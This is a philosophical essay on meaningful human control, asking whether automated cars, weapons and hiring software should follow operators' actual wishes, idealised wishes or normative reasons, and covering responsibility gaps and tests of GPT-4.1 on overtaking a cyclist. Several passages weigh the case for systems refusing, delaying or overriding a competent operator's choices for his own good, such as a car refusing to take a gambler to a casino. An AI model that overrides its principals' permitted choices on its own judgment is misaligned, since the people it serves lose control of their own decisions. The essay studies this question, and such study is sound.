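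A system that tracks normative reasons or ideal motivations could restore the safeguard. But a system that can refuse a murderer can also refuse a smoker, and refusing the smoker may be paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's article *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action that is justified only by that person's own welfare, interests or values. Under this definition, the weapon that spares civilians and the car that spares the flowers are not paternalistic, but a car that keeps the childless gambler at home is, at least if its refusal counts as interference.

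Even Mill allowed some interference for a person's own sake. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this did not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he does not desire to fall into the river. Williams's man with the bottle of petrol is a similar case. But if the bridge is merely risky, and the man is an adult who can think clearly, Mill says others should warn him and let him decide.

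Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalists would prevent a person from harming himself only if his choice is substantially non-voluntary, for example because he is misinformed or not in his right mind, or if they need to stop him briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes protect people even from voluntary choices. A system that tracks an operator's normative reasons can be paternalistic in the hard sense, since a well-informed, voluntary choice may still be bad.

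Soft paternalism allows a system to correct only mistakes serious enough to make us doubt that the person chose the result. It doesn't justify tracking what he would want if he were fully informed, even if the system corrects only his ignorance and confusion and leaves his aims alone. Full information is a much higher standard than voluntariness, since people voluntarily take jobs, marry and eat lunch while knowing a small fraction of the relevant facts. A car allowed to stop its passenger whenever his fully informed self would have chosen differently could stop him on most days.

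### The authority of a hypothetical self

A defender of ideal motivations may deny that such a system is paternalistic. On this view, the car that takes the gambler home carries out his own idealized will, and so respects his autonomy more than a car that obeys his craving.

Isaiah Berlin attacked this line of thought in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), calling it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. He objected to the further claim that, if it is for their good, they have really willed it and nobody is coercing them. This claim is dangerous because it removes the need for a justification. Someone who admits that his car overrides the gambler has to show that the benefit is worth it, but he will see no need to do so if he thinks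 that the gambler's true self ordered the trip home.

David Enoch is more sympathetic to hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two things people value as autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word on matters that are one's own business, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot give a person the last word, but it can show whether some treatment fits his commitments. If the gambler cares most deeply about independence and is about to lose everything that makes him independent, the car that takes him home protects his non-alienation but overrides his sovereignty.

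So acting on someone's ideal will can respect his autonomy in one way and violate it in another. Control seems closer to sovereignty. Controlling a car means having a say in where it goes, and a person can live fully in line with his commitments without having any say over his car. The refusal may be good for the gambler, and he may be grateful for it next week, but he does not control the car when it drives him home.

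Hypothetical choices have a better claim to authority when there is no actual choice for them to overrule. If a patient is unconscious, relatives and doctors often try to decide as he would have decided. This takes no decision away from him, because he is unable to make one. Automated systems often have to act in similar circumstances. If a road closes while the passenger is asleep, the car has to choose a detour, and it can reasonably take the one he would have preferred. Someone who thinks systems should track actual motivations can accept this without allowing the car to overrule a passenger who is awake and has made up his mind.

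An operator can also authorise a refusal in advance, without appeal to a hypothetical self. Dworkin's article uses the example of Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and to ignore any later order to release him. The gambler could similarly tell his car on a calm Sunday never to take him to a casino, just as people in many countries can ask gambling venues to turn them away. Both the ban and Friday's request would then be things he actually wants or wanted. Since the ban is more distal, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's first rule would make the car refuse the trip.

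This gives the car's refusal an authority that idealisation could not, because the gambler himself asked for it. But he may later have a good reason to lift the ban, such as his sister's wedding in the casino's restaurant. The car then has to let him change his instructions, but not so easily that he can do it during a craving. This method also protects only people who want protection, and the commander is unlikely to tell her weapon to disobey her.

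### Declining, warning, delaying and overriding

Much also depends on how the car responds to the gambler's request. It could refuse to drive him but leave him free to drive by hand or call a taxi. It could warn him and then go where he asks. It could delay the trip or override him, for example by turning round with him inside.

Declining seems the most innocent response, since a friend who refuses to lend a gambler money does not violate his liberty. But the friend may be acting on her own conscience, and a car's refusal needs some other justification. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that omissions can also be paternalistic if they substitute one person's judgement for another's on matters within the other's control. How much a refusal restricts the operator depends on his alternatives. If the car has no steering wheel and he has no other transport, its refusal to move keeps him at home as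 effectively as a locked door would.

A warning leaves the decision to the gambler and may improve it. The car could tell him how much he has lost this year and then take him to the casino if he still wants to go. The car would still be tracking his actual motivations, because it acts on whatever he wants after hearing the warning. But warnings turn into pressure if they are repeated often enough. They are also useless against someone who already knows the relevant facts, such as the commander.

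Delay works better against a craving. The car might wait half an hour and then ask the gambler to confirm the trip, which is a minor inconvenience if he has a settled wish to go. Feinberg's soft paternalist can accept this as a check on whether the choice is voluntary, and a defender of actual motivations can accept it as a way to find out what the gambler wants for longer than a few minutes. Delaying every trip would be a bad policy, because a delayed trip to hospital can be as harmful as a refused one.

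Overriding an operator is hardest to justify when it is for his own good, since it takes away control he was exercising, and easier to justify when other people are in danger. In the revenge case, the car can decline to leave the road, but it need not lock the doors to stop the man from getting out and trampling the flowers himself. The weapon also only has to decline to fire, unless the commander can fire it by hand. In that case, preventing the attack would mean disabling the manual trigger. The civilians' lives would justify this if anything could, but a mistaken override might leave her own soldiers defenceless.

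The tracking conditionals cover only whether the system performs an action, so they obscure these differences. We can fix this by treating "drive there", "warn him and then drive there" and "wait half an hour" as separate actions and asking which of them a given target favours. A well-informed gambler might want his car to make him wait and still resent being driven home. Someone who weighs all the normative reasons might also choose the delay. When the actions are separated this way, the three targets differ less on self-destructive choices than the table suggests. They still differ greatly on the commander, because no warning or delay will change her settled aim.

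### Boundaries with freedom inside them

A designer could limit the range of reasons that the system considers, instead of looking for one target that gives the right answer everywhere. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that every system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven are among the paper's thirteen authors.

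The term extends the car industry's "operational design domain", the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function, such as certain types of road and weather. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. In their example, a hammer can serve as a weapon but ought to be used for nails. Responsibility for using a hammer properly plainly lies with the user. They think responsibility is often much less clear for complex systems that combine people and AI, which is why the limits need to be stated.

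Kozlovski applies the idea to his two cases. The domain could exclude driving onto lawns or off designated roads, except in an emergency. It could also exclude evaluating a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. The car would then spare the flowers and take the gambler to the casino, which none of the three targets achieved alone. Kozlovski presents this as a supplement to Veluwenkamp's view, since the car still tracks normative reasons, but only those within a predefined set. Someone who thinks the car should track actual motivations could also adopt it, with the car following the passenger's wishes wherever the boundaries leave him a choice.

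The proposal also works well for the commander, if the laws of war mark the boundary and the weapon can apply them. Within that boundary, she decides what to attack. The rule that destinations are private is harder to defend. If a man tells his car that he is going to his former wife's house to kill her, the car should not ignore it. The domain therefore needs an exception for serious harm to others. That exception might also cover the college fund, depending on how serious the harm must be and how directly the car must contribute to it.

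Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the task of drawing these lines to designers and developers, who should first describe the environment in which the system will work and then find out which moral reasons matter there. They suggest reviewing literature and past cases, holding interviews and workshops, and coding the answers for the values they express. For an automated car, the relevant reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and personal freedom, such as independence for older people. For software that screens job applicants, an employer might want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants might care about how they present themselves. The researchers acknowledge that such reasons can conflict and ask for an inclusive process and clear communication of the result.

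Interviews and workshops reveal what the participants actually value, but the domain is supposed to contain what the system *ought* to do, and the participants may be wrong about that. If all the drivers in a workshop want cars to push through crowds of pedestrians, a designer who leaves this out is relying on something other than their actual motivations. If she includes it, the boundary is only as good as their judgment. The people who define the domain therefore still have to choose between actual motivations and ideal motivations or normative reasons. The choice is easier to handle at this stage because they can discuss it in advance, consult the people the system will affect, and publish the result. The gambler would also know before he bought the car which instructions it would not follow.

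When an operator wants something wrong or self-destructive, the system's boundaries have to hold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention two that can override an operator: geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of certain areas, and flight envelope protection, which prevents pilots from giving commands that would take an aircraft outside its operating limits. They consider moral boundaries much harder to enforce, because many morally relevant things cannot be quantified and people disagree about them. They say these boundaries will stay blurred, so it is crucial that humans, not AI agents, decide if and when the system should depart from them.

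Letting humans set the boundary aside is sensible when a driver has to cross a lawn to avoid a child and the car sees only a forbidden area, but it leaves open which humans may decide. If the operator may always do so, the boundary will not stop a man who wants to ruin his neighbour's flowers. If only a supervisor may, an honest driver may have to wait for permission in an emergency. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people have the ability and authority to influence the system, in keeping with their responsibility, and that they be able to bring it back inside its moral domain. This favours a rule that always lets the operator make the system more cautious but requires someone else's agreement to make it less cautious. Even that rule fails if stopping is the dangerous option, as it can be on a motorway.

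More recent work on putting meaningful human control into practice has not settled which reasons a system should track. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from work on weapons, transport, health care and related ideas about oversight. Its tracking principle concerns a system's responsiveness to "human (moral) reasons and intentions to act", and adds that the system must act in ways that are explicitly and implicitly acceptable to humans. Intentions are actual motivations, but "acceptable" could mean what people do accept or what they ought to accept. The commander's intentions may be unacceptable in both senses, and the principle does not specify whether intentions or acceptability should then take priority.

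Calvert leaves the details of how a system can meet human intentions and reasons outside the paper's scope because they lie deep in the system's technical design. The reasons will come from people both close to the system and further away, and someone has to define and validate them for each system. Leaving this out is reasonable for a general framework, but an engineer building the gambler's car will find no instruction there about whether it should follow the gambler's wishes, his interests or his better judgement.

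The same principle does help people whose machines refuse them, because under it both those near a system's operation and those further away should be able to contest its tracking performance. Calvert draws on a framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues, which calls for explanations of a system's behaviour and, on request, review by people with the authority and ability to change the decision. A refusal that the gambler can challenge in this way is easier to defend than one based on what a better version of him would want, because the reviewer can hear what he actually has to say.

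## Which choice helps to say who is responsible

If a machine has harmed someone, people will want to know who is responsible, so a reviewer who takes up a complaint may have to establish that as well as change the machine's decision. The demand for meaningful human control arose largely because people feared that nobody would be responsible for such harm. In the second half of his 2022 paper, Veluwenkamp argues that his own recommendation, to track normative reasons, creates a problem for assigning responsibility.

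### The incompatibility argument

His argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for anyone, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

He concludes that meaningful human control, as its proponents first defended it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

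To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp draws on Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on autonomous weapons. Sparrow asked who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that we would normally call a war crime. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found none of these answers satisfactory, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. Veluwenkamp sees two worries here. There may be no appropriate person who is responsible, or there may be one whom we can't identify, because too many people built the system or nobody can interpret its algorithms. He thinks an account of control has to deal with both. Suppose a weapon counted as being under meaningful human control if and only if it always chose the option with the fewest casualties. That is a fine aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, we still wouldn't know whom to hold responsible.

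He quotes other writers for the second premise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people whose reasons matter helps to determine which of them control a system, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues write that, to the extent that a vehicle fully responds to drivers' intentions, "they are fully responsible for what the vehicle does". The idea is attractive because it connects a person to an outcome even if she did nothing at the time to cause it, as is usual with automation.

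### Driving to one's mother

The third premise relies on a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced in 1970. A reason is agent-relative if its description refers back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. In Veluwenkamp's example, I have a reason to drive to my mother. If I have it because she is *my* mother, it is agent-relative. If I have it because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and I would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much.

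Classical utilitarians think only the total amount of happiness matters, so for them all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have better results, and they typically treat the reason not to steal as agent-relative. On their view, I have a reason not to steal even if other people will then steal more, because my reason concerns my own conduct and not the number of thefts.

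Another of his examples is less clear. He says that my reason to drive carefully, to avoid accidents, is agent-neutral because you would have it too in the same circumstances. But you would also have a reason to visit your mother, and that reason is agent-relative. Reasons of both kinds can apply to everyone, and they differ in whether the aim mentions the person who has it. Careful driving usually serves both the agent-relative aim that I cause no accidents and the agent-neutral aim that there be fewer accidents.

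If classical utilitarianism is true, whatever counts in favour of an automated car's braking is a reason for both its operator and its designer. Even if the car tracks these reasons perfectly, we can't infer that it was under the operator's control rather than the designer's, because the two share all their reasons.

A utilitarian could object that people have different reasons because they can do different things. The operator has a reason to press the brake, but a designer asleep in another city does not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, rely on the same principle, that people have reasons to do only what they can do. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 claim that any reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer. But the objection doesn't show that the tracking condition helps to say who is responsible. The operator and the designer differ in what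 they could do and what they knew, and those differences fall under the tracing condition. The car tracks the considerations for and against its braking, which are the same for both people.

One could go further than the third premise and argue that successful tracking of normative reasons never leads us to a wrongdoer, even if every reason is agent-relative. Read strictly, the tracking condition allows a system to do only what the target favours. Suppose there is always most reason not to do what is wrong, and a car wrongly injures a cyclist. If the target is normative reasons, the car failed to track them. Had it tracked them, any injury would have been justified and nobody would be to blame for it. Tracking actual motivations, by contrast, can point to a wrongdoer. When a weapon carries out the unlawful attack that its commander wanted, the fact that it tracked her intentions is evidence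 against her.

### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp thinks defenders of meaningful human control have three options. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, and many of them already write as if they do. He sees this as a drawback, because many moral theories are committed to agent-neutral reasons and many people outside philosophy accept some version of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. He adds that even some deontologists regard many reasons as agent-neutral. The reason to prevent a crash is plausibly one of them, so this option might not help much with cars.

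They can also define tracking by motivating reasons. The account would then be compatible with any moral theory, since people have motivations whichever theory is true. But its defenders could no longer appeal to the theories of individual responsibility.

He prefers to reject the second premise. The system should still track the relevant normative reasons and facts, but only the tracing condition determines who is responsible. The people in control are then those who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it, so we can trace its actions to them. One advantage is that the car can respond to reasons that belong to no particular person, while a crash inquiry looks for the person responsible by asking who knew what.

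I doubt that tracing can do this without any help from tracking.

 

Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. People debated whether responsibility lay with the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed the car on public roads, or Uber itself. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming the test driver or an engineer would not satisfy the tracing condition. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technically feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

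This requirement reintroduces some tracking of actual intentions. The test driver is responsible for the car's failure to brake only if the car would have braked had she decided that it should. An engineer is responsible only if a different decision by him at some time would have changed what the car did. So Veluwenkamp's preferred option allows a car to act without tracking people's actual intentions at many moments, but somebody's actual decisions must affect what it does at some point.

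### Whose motivation, and about whom?

The option of tracking motivating reasons also depends on Veluwenkamp's claim that these reasons are "by definition agent-relative", because they are the mental states of agents. But a person can have a motivation that doesn't refer to her. Suppose Lucy brakes because she wants there to be fewer accidents, whoever causes them. Her reason is agent-neutral by Nagel's definition, which concerns how we describe the reason and not who has it.

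Lucy is thinking about accidents, not about satisfying her desires. On Davidson's analysis, her desire is part of her motivating reason, but she doesn't have to be thinking about it. One might still say that her reason is that braking would satisfy *Lucy's* desire, which does refer to her, but this misdescribes most people's motivation.

His option still works after the correction, because it needs only the weaker claim that motivating reasons belong to particular people. Suppose Lucy and John both want fewer accidents, and a car brakes whenever this aim requires it. We can still test whose motivation the car tracks by imagining that Lucy stops caring while John doesn't. If the car would then brake less, it was tracking hers. The test works because one person's actual desires can change while another's stay the same.

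### Two neighbours and one car

Ideal motivations may not allow this test. If Smith's original claim is right and all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, Lucy's ideal self could not stop caring about accidents while John's still cared. Agent-neutral reasons never single anyone out, but whether ideal motivations do depends on what the shared desires are about.

Suppose Lucy and John share an automated car and have both booked it for six o'clock by mistake. Lucy has promised to take a friend to choir practice, and John has promised each of two colleagues a lift to the station. The car can't make both trips, so it has to follow the ideal motivations of one of them.

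Suppose every ideal agent wants *that I keep my promises*. Lucy's ideal self then wants Lucy to keep her promises, and John's wants John to keep his, so the car goes to the friend if it tracks Lucy's ideal motivations and to the colleagues if it tracks John's. Now suppose every ideal agent wants *that promises be kept*, and as many as possible if they can't all be. The car then goes to the colleagues, whichever neighbour's ideal motivations it tracks.

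Let W(x, p) mean that x's ideal self wants p, and let K(x) mean that x keeps x's own promises. The two desires are:

∀x W(x, K(x))

∀x W(x, ∀y K(y))

Both formulas describe convergence, since they apply to every agent. The desire is agent-relative in the first formula, because what each agent wants refers back to that agent, and agent-neutral in the second, because it doesn't. Convergence alone therefore doesn't make reasons agent-neutral. Smith's newer list of shared desires seems to contain both kinds. An ideal agent wants all agents to be able to satisfy their desires, which is agent-neutral, and wants not to interfere with them herself, which is agent-relative.

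If the shared desires are all agent-neutral, Lucy's and John's ideal motivations necessarily favour the same actions by the car, so a car that tracks hers also tracks his. The third premise of the incompatibility argument then applies to ideal motivations as much as to normative reasons. The premise doesn't apply to ideal motivations if ideal agents want different things, as Williams thought they might. Lucy's corrected desires could include a wish for quieter streets that John's corrected desires lack. A car that tracked this wish would be tracking a desire of Lucy's and not of John's, even though the wish isn't about her.

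But a system can track a person's ideal motivations without that person being responsible for what it does. The car that goes to Lucy's friend responds to a promise Lucy made, but if she has since forgotten the promise or decided to break it, she didn't decide where the car went. A clearer case is a medical device that treats an unconscious patient as he would have wanted. It tracks only his ideal motivations, yet we wouldn't hold him responsible for what it does.

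### Herbert and April

Whether an operator can answer for a system that followed motivations she never had also depends on what we mean by responsibility. Kozlovski explains three senses of the word with the story of Herbert, a human resources executive. Herbert interviews and ranks the applicants for a job, offers it to Abigail and rejects April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean any of the following:

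* Herbert is accountable. He knew enough and had enough control for blame or sanctions to be appropriate.
* Herbert is answerable. He is in a position to explain or justify the decision.
* The decision is attributable to Herbert. It reflects his own values and commitments, and so shows something about who he is.

In another version, which Kozlovski takes from a 2022 paper by Baum and others, Herbert rejects April because accredited software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and can't see how it reaches its recommendations. Kozlovski concludes that he isn't responsible in any of the three senses. He doesn't know that he is discriminating, he can only pass on the software's recommendation like a messenger, and the rejection doesn't express any of his values.

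We can add a version in which the software explains its recommendations but follows Herbert's ideal motivations. The software predicts that a better-informed Herbert would care a lot about how long new employees stay, although the actual Herbert doesn't. It recommends rejecting April because she has changed jobs often. This is unfair to her, since she changed jobs only when the army posted her husband somewhere new.

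Herbert can be accountable for this rejection without sharing the motivation behind it. If he read the explanation and signed the letter when he could easily have asked April about her career, we can blame him, just as we can blame a manager who approves a colleague's bad decision. If the software sends out rejections by itself, we can blame him at most for using it, and only if he should have foreseen this sort of result. Tracking his actual motivations wouldn't guarantee that he was accountable either, because software trained on his past decisions might reproduce a prejudice that he doesn't know he has and had no reason to suspect.

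Answerability is harder. Herbert can tell April that a better-informed version of himself would have cared about staff turnover, but she can fairly ask why that should matter to her. To justify the decision, he has to mention something that counts in favour of it, such as the cost of training replacements. If that cost really does count in favour of the decision, it is a normative reason, and his hypothetical desires add nothing to the justification. People can also defend a decision by citing good reasons that didn't motivate them. Normative reasons therefore seem a better target for answerability than ideal motivations, provided the operator can find out what those reasons are.

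The reasons for a choice don't always suffice to justify it. In another of Kozlovski's examples, an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, although the reasons would have allowed either choice. A doctor can't justify this by mentioning A's age or general health, because other facts favour B. She needs to know which trade-offs the designers built into the system. Kozlovski describes Ruth Chang's view that when neither option is better and they aren't equally good, a person can create a new reason for one by committing herself to it. If the doctor has made such a commitment, she can cite it. But a commitment she would have made under ideal conditions presumably creates no reason on Chang's view, because she hasn't actually made it.

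The operator's own motivations matter most for attributability. A rejection based on staff turnover shows nothing about Herbert's values, because he doesn't care about turnover. A decision can still be attributable to him if the software corrects him in the light of something he does care about. Suppose he sincerely believes in fair hiring but, when tired, favours applicants who resemble him. Software that removed this effect would express his values better than some of his own decisions do. But if the idealisation has to supply a commitment he doesn't already have, the decision isn't attributable to him, however sound the reasoning behind it.

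Herbert could also read the explanation, come to agree that turnover matters, and endorse the rejection as his own. He could then be responsible for it in all three senses, but only because he now has the motivation. This won't happen reliably. Kozlovski warns that when several options are reasonable, people may not bother to contest a system's recommendation, and so may gradually lose ownership of their decisions.

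### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

The incompatibility argument assumes that an account of meaningful human control has to say who is responsible, but this was only part of the original aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted to avoid unreasonable risks and to ensure that people have somewhere to turn if things go wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later proposed designing for meaningful human control as a way to address responsibility gaps "in their entirety". Kozlovski lists four such gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

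Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that harms caused by autonomous machines leave any responsibility gaps. They hold that no one is to blame for some of these harms, and that for the others the appropriate blame is indirect and we can attribute it to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

In their 2024 paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a situation in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, somebody has a reason to attribute it, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible to attribute.

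Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument works against responsibility gaps as they define them, but they acknowledge that there are other useful conceptions. Someone who worries about autonomous weapons can say, without claiming that any blame is fitting, that nobody is to blame for a death and that it would have been better to arrange things so that somebody was answerable for it. Their argument does not apply to a gap of this kind.

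They think the real problem is a control gap, which occurs when an agent's actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most machines lack this ability, but engineers can build them to behave as if they had it. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol impairs his ability to respond to reasons, so he exposes others to an unacceptable risk even if he hits no one. A sober, careful driver who is dazzled by the sun may cause a terrible accident without having a control gap.

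Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who make and regulate machines, whom they call enablers, have a duty to prevent or close control gaps. Meaningful human control is one way to do this. Enablers can also try to give a machine full moral agency, surround it with safety barriers, or restrict where it may operate.

If meaningful human control is meant to close control gaps, that aim supports tracking normative reasons, at least moral ones, more directly than the comparison with addicts did. A machine that emulates moral control has to respond to the moral reasons that apply. The operator's actual intentions still matter when she steps in to correct the machine. Her ideal motivations matter only to the extent that they match the moral reasons. For example, if a better-informed Herbert would still treat April unfairly, software that tracks what he would want has a control gap.

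The change also makes the second premise of the incompatibility argument less important, because enablers can be to blame for a control gap even if the machine tracked none of their reasons. In April's case, somebody chose the procedure that replaced Herbert's preferences with ones he never had. If the procedure exposes applicants to an unacceptable risk of unfair treatment, that person may be directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for April's rejection.

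Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far, however, when they say that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers. A machine might be unacceptably risky because of a flaw that even a careful tester could not have found, and they accept that non-culpable ignorance is an excuse. There would then be a control gap and perhaps a serious harm, but nobody to blame, which is much of what people feared when they first wrote about responsibility gaps.

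Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. In 2022 he had required an account of meaningful human control to ensure both that the right people are responsible and that we can find out who they are. Once we separate the two problems, no single condition has to solve both. A record of who approved the idealisation in Herbert's software would help to identify the person to blame, whether the software tracks what Herbert actually wants or what he ideally would want. Control misalignment depends more on which of these the software tracks, because tracking what he ideally would want moves decisions from Herbert, who signs the letters,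 to whoever specified the ideal conditions.

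## Whether either target can be specified and checked

Whoever specifies the ideal conditions for Herbert's software also has to show that it tracks what Herbert would want under those conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, so a good record isn't enough. An inspector has to work out which behaviour would match the target in a given situation, without relying on what the system did. She then has to vary the target and check whether the system's behaviour changes with it.

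Actual motivations are easier to specify and check than ideal ones. Lucy can tell her car that she is going to her sister's house instead of home, and the inspector can watch which road it takes. A better-informed Lucy is hypothetical and cannot instruct the car, so the inspector can only compare its behaviour with a prediction of what that Lucy would want. If the prediction comes from the car's designers, the inspector cannot tell from the comparison whether their theory of what Lucy would want is correct.

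### From instructions to informed preferences

Kozlovski treats tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. He cites Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes several things that an AI system could follow. Four of them concern what a person wants:

* her instructions, taken literally
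* her intentions, or what she meant by the instructions
* her revealed preferences, or what her behaviour suggests she prefers
* her informed preferences, or what she would want if she were rational and well informed

A person's instructions and behaviour are evidence of her actual motivations, which include her intentions. Informed preferences are a kind of ideal motivation. Gabriel also considers a person's interests and moral values, which are closer to normative reasons.

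Instructions are easy to record but always incomplete. Kozlovski imagines a car passenger who plans to be home in time for a football match. She obviously doesn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed, but she wouldn't think to say so. Software that understands ordinary language can often fill such gaps, and it can ask her when it is unsure.

Behaviour can help where she has given no instruction, but it is easy to misread. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 how serious this problem is. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they go about getting it. If π is a person's behaviour, R her preferences and p the process that turns preferences into behaviour, then

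π = p(R).

An observer sees only a person's behavior, and many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them could produce it. A man who goes to the casino every Friday may want to gamble, or he may want to stop but be bad at resisting. Someone who always does what best satisfies his preferences behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who always does what least satisfies them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't generally pick out the right combination, so the observer also needs assumptions about how people fail to act on their preferences.

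This makes the difference between actual and ideal motivations less sharp in practice. A system that infers someone's actual preferences from her behaviour must already decide which of her actions were lapses, which is part of idealising her preferences. But the system can also ask her what she wants, which it cannot do with her ideal self. She may answer badly, or differently on Friday and Sunday, but even conflicting answers are evidence about preferences she actually has.

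Researchers can also ask people whether they felt in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) compares a mode in which drivers always have access to the controls with one in which control passes back and forth between driver and car. Participants reported feeling more in control when they had continuous access, although one complained of being unable to influence the speed. Such reports are useful evidence of what drivers want from a car but weaker evidence of tracking, because the drivers in the lorry platoon could have felt in control until they missed the exit.

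### Overtaking a cyclist

Two connected studies of automated driving show how far researchers have got in specifying human reasons and testing for them. For *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (2026), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reason, such as safety, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The last four interviews added no new category.

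The interviewers also showed a video of an automated car behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road, where a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The experts ranked the intentions of three parties. The passenger wants to reach the office on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the policymaker drew the line for public safety. One expert declined, because he or she thought that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter, not preferences. The other 17 answered as follows:

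| Whose intention | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The passenger is the closest thing to an operator in this scene, and nobody ranked her first.

Suryana and colleagues adopt Veluwenkamp's distinction and define reasons as normative, not motivating. But they collected 18 experts' beliefs about what the normative reasons are, and in the ranking task they even used the three parties' intentions as a proxy for reasons. The experts are well informed, so their opinions deserve more weight than a random passenger's. However, most of them work in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and if they share a mistake, interviewing more people like them won't reveal it.

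The study also casts doubt on the proximity scale. The researchers sorted the experts' statements into moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, and measured their agreement with each other using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion, which a car in traffic can't do. If trained readers with a written list disagree this much about how distal a reason is, an algorithm that always favours the more distal reason will often depend on a disputable classification.

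Even an agreed list of reasons doesn't determine what the car should do. Some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky. Others cited it as a reason to overtake, because holding up traffic also creates risks.

*CARE-Drive* uses the thirteen categories to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a similar scene and asked each to decide whether the car should overtake. They ran each set-up 30 times. Without the list of reasons, no version chose to overtake in any run. With the list and some principles for weighing the reasons, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest version overtook in at most 11 of 30 runs in any set-up.

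The researchers then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the circumstances for the largest version. They fitted a statistical model to its choices, which gives these probabilities of overtaking:

| Change from the baseline | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (oncoming vehicle 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, passenger not in a hurry) | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
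| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The effect of the oncoming vehicle looks like tracking. The passenger's hurry made the model more cautious, which doesn't look like tracking what she wants, since she wants to arrive sooner. If her hurry is no good reason to cross a double line, it should have made no difference. The last row is worse, because a limit on the length of an explanation isn't a reason for or against overtaking. The model seems to have responded to an irrelevant feature, like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them.

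The agreement with the experts is less impressive than the sensitivity test. The researchers chose the set-up that most often matched the experts' supposed verdict in favour of overtaking, so the match is not independent evidence. *CARE-Drive* attributes that verdict to a clear majority of experts, but in the interview study several said the car should overtake, one said it should stay behind, and many of the others only predicted what it would do. The test always includes all thirteen reasons together, so nobody can tell which of them changed the decision. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the paper appeared, but researchers can apply the same method to newer ones.

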